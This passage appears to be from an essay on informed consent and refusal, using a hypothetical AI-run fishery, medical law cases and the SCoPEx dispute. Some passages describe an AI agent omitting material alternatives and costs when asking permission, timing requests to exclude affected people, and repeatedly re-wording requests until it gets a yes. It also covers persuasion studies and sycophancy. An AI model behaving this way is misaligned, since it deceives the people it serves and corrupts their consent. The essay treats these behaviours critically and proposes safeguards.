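In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose using language models in medical consent. A patient first talks to her doctor and then questions the model at home for as long as she likes. The model produces a report of what she asked and what she may have misunderstood. The doctor goes through those points with her before taking her consent.

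Allen and colleagues note that patients often keep questions to themselves because they think the questions are trivial or worry about wasting the doctor's time. On the coast, a deckhand who would never challenge the company's engineer at a council meeting could ask the assistant at midnight what happens to his wages if the skipper's quota falls. Surgeons also vary in which risks they mention, even from one patient to the next, whereas a model could give everyone the same basic facts. Allen and colleagues also want a model to help patients prepare for conversations with their families, which would suit a people that makes decisions together.

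The company's agent may have information that no person has, because it has a record of every closure it has ordered and every message it has sent. People would lose that information if they refused to question the agent.

The medical proposal works partly because the doctor understands the operation and can catch the model's mistakes. On the coast, there may be nobody who knows enough to correct the assistant, and the company that pays for it wants people to consent. The assistant's command of the language also needs checking, because a model has few texts to learn from in a language with a few thousand speakers. It may confuse the names of seasons or fishing grounds while sounding fluent. A speaker who has not seen the original could translate some of the assistant's answers back, so that the adviser can compare the translation with the original.

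### Persuasion

A system that explains things well may also be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

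The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them did not close the gap. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

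The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. In a typical conversation it made about 37 checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was false.

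Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to persuade, so an assistant told to inform may not have the same effect. The results show what the company could achieve by changing the instructions, and that people on the coast probably wouldn't notice. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing national politics with strangers. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, so skippers may be harder to sway about fishing.

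When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for an election held months after the conversation, but less so for consent. A council that votes the morning after its members talk to the assistant may sign a ten-year contract based on opinions that will not last a year. The follow-up doesn't show how quickly the effect fades, but waiting some weeks between the last conversation and the vote would be only a small inconvenience.

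The company can also make the assistant persuasive without telling it to persuade anyone. If the company keeps whichever version leads the most communities to sign, it will end up with one whose answers encourage signing, even if the assistant has no goals of its own. Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so a skipper who writes "my boat should be fine, shouldn't it?" may get the answer he hoped for.

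### An agent that asks for its own permission

An agent that seeks consent to its own action also chooses what to disclose. Suppose it asks the council, "May I close the northern ground for a month to protect young fish?" Its records show that two weeks would protect nearly as many, and that the closure would cost small boats the most in fuel. The request contains nothing false, but the council would probably answer differently if it knew what the records show. The agent could also send the request on a day when most of the small boats are at sea.

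The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* worried about leaving disclosure to doctors' discretion. Similarly, the council should decide what a request must contain rather than leave that to the agent. It could require the agent to state the alternatives it considered, who would be worse off under each, what it does not know, and what will happen if nobody answers. The council should also set the hours when requests may arrive.

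A form does not help if the agent fills it in selectively, so someone else should be able to read the records behind the request. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a separate model given a record of a model's past behaviour predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. The council would therefore lose little by having a different system, or a statistician, review the agent's history before the vote.

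### Conditions for relying on the answers

The council could use the assistant from the first day to explain documents that its adviser has already checked. It should require more before treating the assistant or the agent as a source of evidence.

The council needs a record of the system's checked predictions, with separate scores for what the system would do, why it did it, and what followed. A good record in arithmetic or national politics doesn't show that the system can predict effects on the coast, and one version's record may not apply to the next. The system should give dated, numerical forecasts before the outcomes are known. If it has no record, the council can start one by having it predict small matters, such as how many boats will appeal against a quota next month.

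The second source has to be independent of the developer. Another product from the same company is a weak check because the two may share training data, instructions and mistakes. Even models from different companies can share general assumptions about how AI assistants behave, so at least one source should not be a model. It could be another port's records, a test the adviser runs, or the skippers' own forecasts.

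The community should choose the people who interpret the answers. These people need to be able to tell the council "the assistant is wrong about this" without losing their jobs. They also need time. If 200 members each had one conversation containing 37 claims, an adviser who spent five minutes on each claim would need more than 600 hours. She could check a random sample instead. If she found no errors in 300 claims, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1 per cent, unless errors were concentrated in a few conversations. Limiting the length and speed of the assistant's messages would reduce both her work and the assistant's persuasive advantage.

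There should also be a full record of what the system told people. In private conversations, it could tell the owners of large boats that quotas will favour efficiency and the owners of small ones that quotas will protect tradition, and neither group would know what the other had been told. With a record, the adviser could compare the answers. The record also matters for the contract, because if the assistant assured skippers that no boat would lose more than a tenth of its quota, the company should have to honour that under the UN workshop's rule of reasonable understanding.

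The people should hold this record because it is sensitive. Someone who asks whether the system would still let him pay off his boat has revealed that he owes money on it. The company could use a few hundred such conversations to work out which families were wavering and how little it would take to win them over.

### Simulated residents

Instead of talking to people, a company could ask a model to play them. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) simulated how Canadians might receive their government's national AI strategy. It used 3,200 AI agents, each given the education, job, language and use of technology of a real respondent to a survey of adults' skills. The agents rated 20 policies, and 99.5 per cent of their ratings of support fell in the upper half of the scale, compared with 35.9 per cent of their ratings of whether the policy would work. Among agents based on people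 who had never used a digital device, 12.3 per cent of ratings of personal benefit were in the upper half.

Das and colleagues say that the responses are not estimates of Canadian public opinion, though a government could quote the first figure as near-unanimous approval. They cite evidence that language models flatten differences within identity groups and that simulated discussions drift towards agreement. Only nine of the 20 policies had both agents who rated them low throughout and agents who rated them high throughout, so the other 11 had no such disagreement to simulate.

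Other simulations have done better. Das and colleagues describe one in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did two weeks later. But even if a perfect future simulation predicted that the coastal council would vote yes, the company would not have the council's consent. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient who is awake would agree to an operation still has to ask him, because only his agreement gives her permission to operate.

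The same goes for a people. A prediction of the council's vote does not release the company from any duty, just as an imagined decision by a fully informed public has no authority over the actual public. Simulated residents cannot bargain, or find out next year that they were misled and withdraw. Adding up 3,200 individual ratings would also bypass the council. The company would choose which residents to simulate, what to tell them and how often to run the simulation before reporting the result.

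Simulation can still help the company prepare. The agents in the Canadian study objected to the cost of taking part, to rights that were hard to use and to a lack of community control. If the company found similar objections in a simulation, it could change its offer before approaching the council, and then ask the council whether those were the right objections. But to make the simulated people resemble the coast's families, the company would need to interview those families at length, and they would have to agree to the interviews first.

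## Whether a refusal must itself be informed

A company that must inform the council before the council can consent may think that a refusal must be informed too. Suppose the council rejects the quota system after ten minutes, before anyone has read the model disclosure. The company could argue that this refusal is as uninformed as hasty consent would have been and should count for as little.

### The argument for asymmetry

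The usual reply is that consent must meet certain conditions before it counts because the fishers can lose a great deal by giving it. They give up a claim against the company, which gains a permission it lacked. A refusal leaves everyone's rights as they were, so there is nothing for such conditions to protect.

The argument looks even stronger given what would follow if the refusal were void. The council would then have made no decision, and the company would still not be allowed to run its system on the coast, because that requires a decision in its favour. To gain anything, the company would have to show that a badly made refusal counts as consent, which is absurd.

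A mistaken refusal also tends to be easier to correct than mistaken consent. The council can usually reverse a refusal next year, but by then mistaken consent may have led to the loss of the fish stock.

The UN texts mostly support requiring consent, but not refusal, to be informed. The United Nations workshop report of 2005 records the belief of many Indigenous representatives that a process may end in consent or non-consent, and that neither outcome should be "predetermined" or regarded as good or bad. Taken alone, this could also support informing people equally well for either answer. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further in its 2018 study, holding that peoples "should not feel compelled to get involved or continue". If a people may leave a consultation partway through, it may refuse without hearing the rest. The workshop report also includes a rule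 on revoking consent after a flawed process, but no equivalent rule for refusals.

One condition does apply to refusal as well as consent, since the Expert Mechanism says both must be free. A rival supplier that bribes councillors to vote no wrongs the people they represent. But the remedy would be a new vote without the bribe, not permission for the company.

The asymmetry applies to refusals but not to prohibitions. If the council also forbids skippers to use forecasting software on their own phones, it changes what they may do, so it has to follow the people's own rules for making laws.

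### *Truman v. Thomas*

The opposing case comes from medicine, where a patient can die because of a decision that violated none of her rights. Claude Thomas was Rena Truman's family doctor in California from 1963 to 1969, and at times he saw her about once a week. He never gave her a Pap smear, a test that can detect cervical cancer early. He testified that he had often told her she needed one and that she had twice declined because of the cost, but his records contain no such advice. He had not told her what might happen if she went without the test. In October 1969 another doctor found a tumour too advanced to remove. She died the following July, aged 30, and her two children sued Thomas.

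In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), Dr. Thomas argued that a doctor has to disclose risks only when the patient agrees to a procedure, and that patients who reject advice should ask about the consequences themselves. The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that patients who decline a test know as little medicine as those who accept it, and that their right to decide matters just as much. It held that if a patient indicates that she will decline even a risk-free test, the doctor must tell her the material risks of going without it.

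The jury had found for Thomas, but the court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he had breached this duty. The court did not find him liable. A new jury might still have found that Truman knew the danger, or that she would have refused even if he had told her, in which case his silence did not cause her death.

The duty fell on Thomas, who had the information, and it did not make Truman's refusal invalid. Her children had also wanted the jury told that a doctor who fails to perform the test on such a patient is liable for the result. The court rejected this instruction because it is the patient who "must ultimately decide". Thomas might have owed damages for leaving her ignorant, but her ignorance would not have entitled him to test her against her will.

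Justice William Clark, dissenting, made almost exactly the asymmetry argument, that consent is not needed where there is no intrusion on the body. He was right about consent, but the majority could agree and still base the duty to inform on the patient's dependence on her doctor. Clark also warned that the ruling would force doctors into a "hard sell".

That warning is more serious for the fishery. The majority stressed that a doctor and a patient do not bargain at arm's length, whereas the company and the council do. The company profits if the council agrees, so its account of what would be lost by refusing is partly an advertisement. It should give that account in its first disclosure, not after the council has refused, and include figures that the people's adviser can check. It should also say who would lose, since in the earlier example refusing would hurt the owners of the larger boats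 and help the owners of the small ones.

The duty to disclose also has a limit. In *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), the California Court of Appeal found that a doctor who had not proposed any further treatment had nothing to disclose. Similarly, a company that has proposed nothing to the council has no duty to tell it about all the software the council doesn't use.

### Refusal as a political act

The lawsuit treated Truman's refusal as the result of a gap in her knowledge. In her 2016 article *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin objects to the usual assumption in talk of informed consent that giving information is tied to getting permission. She writes about "biodefectors", her term for people who resist being drawn into science and medicine. She thinks their refusals have political value and can teach researchers something, because bioethics concentrates on individual choice and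 tends to neglect injustice.

In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), the anthropologist Audra Simpson describes how many Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, refuse Canadian or American citizenship and insist on the authority of their own confederacy. A better offer of citizenship would not meet their objection, because they dispute the state's standing to offer it.

If the coastal council declined the quota system because the company had gone to the ministry for a licence first, another 50 pages on error rates would not address its objection. The company would have to ask the council first. The political account explains why people can reasonably refuse with little technical knowledge, but it does not show that every such refusal is wise, since a council that refuses on principle can leave its crews poorer than they would have chosen to be.

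The Expert Mechanism lists three reasons why a people may withhold consent, and the company's options depend on the reason. If the people judges the proposal to be against its interests, the company can improve the offer. If the process was defective, the company can repair it, and the people may be withholding consent only until that happens. If the people distrusts the whole process because the state does not recognise its rights, the company may be able to do very little.

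### The Saami Council and SCoPEx

All three reasons appear in the Saami Council's objection to a balloon flight over northern Sweden. The flight was part of the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The project's researchers planned to release particles about 20 kilometres up and study how they behaved.

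According to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard team behind the project, the flight planned for June 2021 from Kiruna would only have tested whether a new platform could steer, navigate and communicate. The flight would not have released anything. The team called it "a rather standard stratospheric balloon flight" and cited an estimate of more than 300 such flights worldwide in 2019.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sami. The Saami Council, which represents Sami organisations in four countries, heard about the flight from campaigners and not from Harvard, as *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) recounts. In an open letter of 24 February 2021, the Saami Council's *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), it joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking the project's advisory committee to cancel. They made several objections:

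- Particles in the stratosphere could have catastrophic effects, especially if people started using them and then had to stop abruptly.
- The prospect of a technical fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions.
- The project had arranged the flight without talking to the Sami or, as far as the signatories knew, to the Swedish government.
- The committee judging the project consisted almost entirely of people from the United States.
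- Nobody could separate the test flight from the release of particles that it was meant to prepare.

In the short term, cancelling deprived the team only of engineering data that it needed before any flight with particles. The larger loss was whatever those later flights might have revealed about a technology that could one day limit warming. *Dimming the midnight sun?* points out that supporters of geoengineering might have expected the Sami to sympathize, because midwinter thaws already leave icy snow that keeps reindeer from their pastures.

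By the usual standards of disclosure, the refusal was not well informed. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Saami Council's vice-president, said it had known nothing about solar geoengineering before that February and had reacted "quite instinctively". But the Council had the central facts right. Its letter treated the flight as preparation for a later release, and its *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* granted that the testing might have little or no effect on the surroundings. The Council objected to taking a first step towards making the technology acceptable, and to any attempt to control the atmosphere. More detail about winches and propellers would not have answered either objection. The researchers had also not consulted the Council, so they could not fairly complain that it was uninformed.

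The letter also demanded that the project not go ahead "either in Sweden or elsewhere" and that nobody advance the technology without full global consensus. The asymmetry argument allows a people to refuse the use of its homeland without proof, but it does not cover this wider demand, because a claim about what everyone else should do needs evidence. *Dimming the midnight sun?* suggests that the Council may have demanded too much, because such an "impossibly high bar" could get it excluded from later discussions. That doubt about strategy does not affect the validity of the Council's refusal.

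At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off the flight. The advisory committee recommended a suspension until it had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people, and the team agreed. In June, more than 30 Indigenous organisations asked Harvard in a signed letter to end the project. David Keith, one of its lead scientists, later said that in a public battle between Harvard and Indigenous peoples, "we can't proceed". The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) reported that the team had decided in late 2023 to suspend the project. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributed the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The refusal seems to have worked mainly through publicity, which a less well-connected people might not have been able to attract.

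Campaigners, like companies, can predetermine an outcome. In Australia, an Indigenous organisation consented to an experiment in brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef and sent an observer. The ETC Group, one of the organisations that had alerted the Saami Council, condemned the experiment without mentioning that consent. *Dimming the midnight sun?* concludes that the group seems to care about Indigenous consent only when Indigenous peoples agree with it.

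### Hard cases

In the cases below, the refusal is valid but may still be a mistake.

| Case | Why the refusal may be unwise | What the company may do next |
|---|---|---|
| The council wrongly believes that the system reports catches to the tax office | It gives up a benefit because of an error | Correct the error once, with evidence that the adviser can check |
| The leaders decline the offer without telling the members | Members may see benefits that the leaders missed | Ask the council to publish the offer, but not approach skippers one by one |
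| Some members lose income, or the neighbouring port suffers from overfishing | The costs may be large or unfairly shared | Offer the council different terms |
| The people declines to hear the proposal | It cannot know what it is turning down | Leave an address and go |

The council's consent would have been defective if it had rested on an error about the tax office. A refusal based on such an error gives the company a reason to speak to the council again but no right to proceed. The company should correct the error without asking for another vote. Sometimes an apparent error is really distrust. If the council doubts that the company will keep catch records private, its doubt may be reasonable given how Arizona State University treated the Havasupai, even if it is wrong about this company. The company can best respond with a guarantee, such as keeping the records on the people's own computers.

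Leaders who refuse in private are in something like Thomas's position, because they know what is on offer and the members do not. Their refusal binds the company if the people's rules let them decide, but they may have failed in a duty to their members. The Expert Mechanism leaves such tensions to the people's own laws and institutions. It also recommends that records of a consent process include "diverging opinions", which would be equally useful after a refusal. A one-page minute could state what the company offered, what the people would lose by declining, and who disagreed.

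Sometimes nobody is sure which body may decide. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, one of two Haida band councils approved an experiment that put iron into the sea. The experiment went ahead although many Haida rejected it. Until a people has settled who speaks for it, any one body should be able to stop a project but not to approve it alone.

The neighbouring port's real complaint is about overfishing, not the refusal. It may fairly demand that the coastal people catch less, but they can decide how to share a smaller catch, with or without the company's software. Members who lose income can ask the council to reconsider or elect a different one. The company cannot treat their complaints as consent. Rena Truman's children suffered much of the harm from her decision, but that would not have allowed Thomas to test her by force.

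A people that will not listen is one of the best cases for the asymmetry argument. The Expert Mechanism says that when peoples in voluntary isolation avoid contact with the rest of society, this can express non-consent, and that states must respect it and protect their territories. These peoples may know nothing about a project planned for their land. If a refusal had to be informed to be valid, someone would have to force contact on them before their refusal of contact could count.

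A refusal to hear proposals does not cover warnings. If the company learns that another port's system is about to send 50 boats into the coastal people's waters, it should tell them, preferably through someone who has nothing to sell.

### When asking again becomes pressure

A right to refuse gives people little protection if the company can keep asking until it gets a yes, which may bind them for ten years. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance at any meeting that the council votes yes because of who turns up. If the company asks every quarter for five years and the votes are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If it may ask only once a year, the chance is about 41 per cent. If a yes to one of these annual requests must also survive a second vote at a later meeting, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Real votes are not independent, because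 people remember the arguments, but they also get tired of voting no.

Figures from Colombia show how hard it is to tell whether opponents of a project were persuaded or worn down. The Expert Mechanism cites about 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed three in ten, yet 95 per cent of projects reached "favourable outcomes". If these figures cover the same projects, at least five-sixths of the opposed ones ended favourably. Some companies may have improved their plans until people were content, and others may have outlasted the opposition. In Canada, according to the same study, First Nations sometimes sign benefit agreements for mines they do not want because they believe they cannot object.

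A renewed request is easier to justify if it responds to the reason for the refusal. By his own account, Thomas repeatedly told Truman that she needed a Pap smear, but he never told her why. Explaining the risk of cancer would have helped her more than repeating the reminder. The company should therefore be free to return with a new proposal if it has changed what the council objected to. Otherwise it should wait until the council invites it back or a period set by the council ends. If the people refused to hear the company at all, only they should reopen the matter.

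Even a single request can be coercive. The Expert Mechanism says that a consultation must not restrict a people's access to existing services and rights. If the ministry closed the harbour's ice plant until the council had voted, the council would be under pressure from the first day.

A proposer can also take the same request elsewhere. According to the Saami Council, SCoPEx came to Sweden after Indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped it there, though the Keutsch Group attributed the move to the pandemic and a lack of American launch services. The Harvard Crimson reported that after the Kiruna flight fell through, Keith said the group was considering moving the test back to the United States. No single people faced the same request repeatedly, but a proposer who keeps moving a project may eventually find a place where nobody objects in time. The fishery company should therefore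 have to tell each council which other ports have refused its system, and why.

AI agents make it very easy to repeat a request. The company's agent could send the council a new request every morning, each time using the wording that had come closest to getting a yes. Any limit should count requests from the company and its agents together, and should still apply after the company replaces the agent with a new version.
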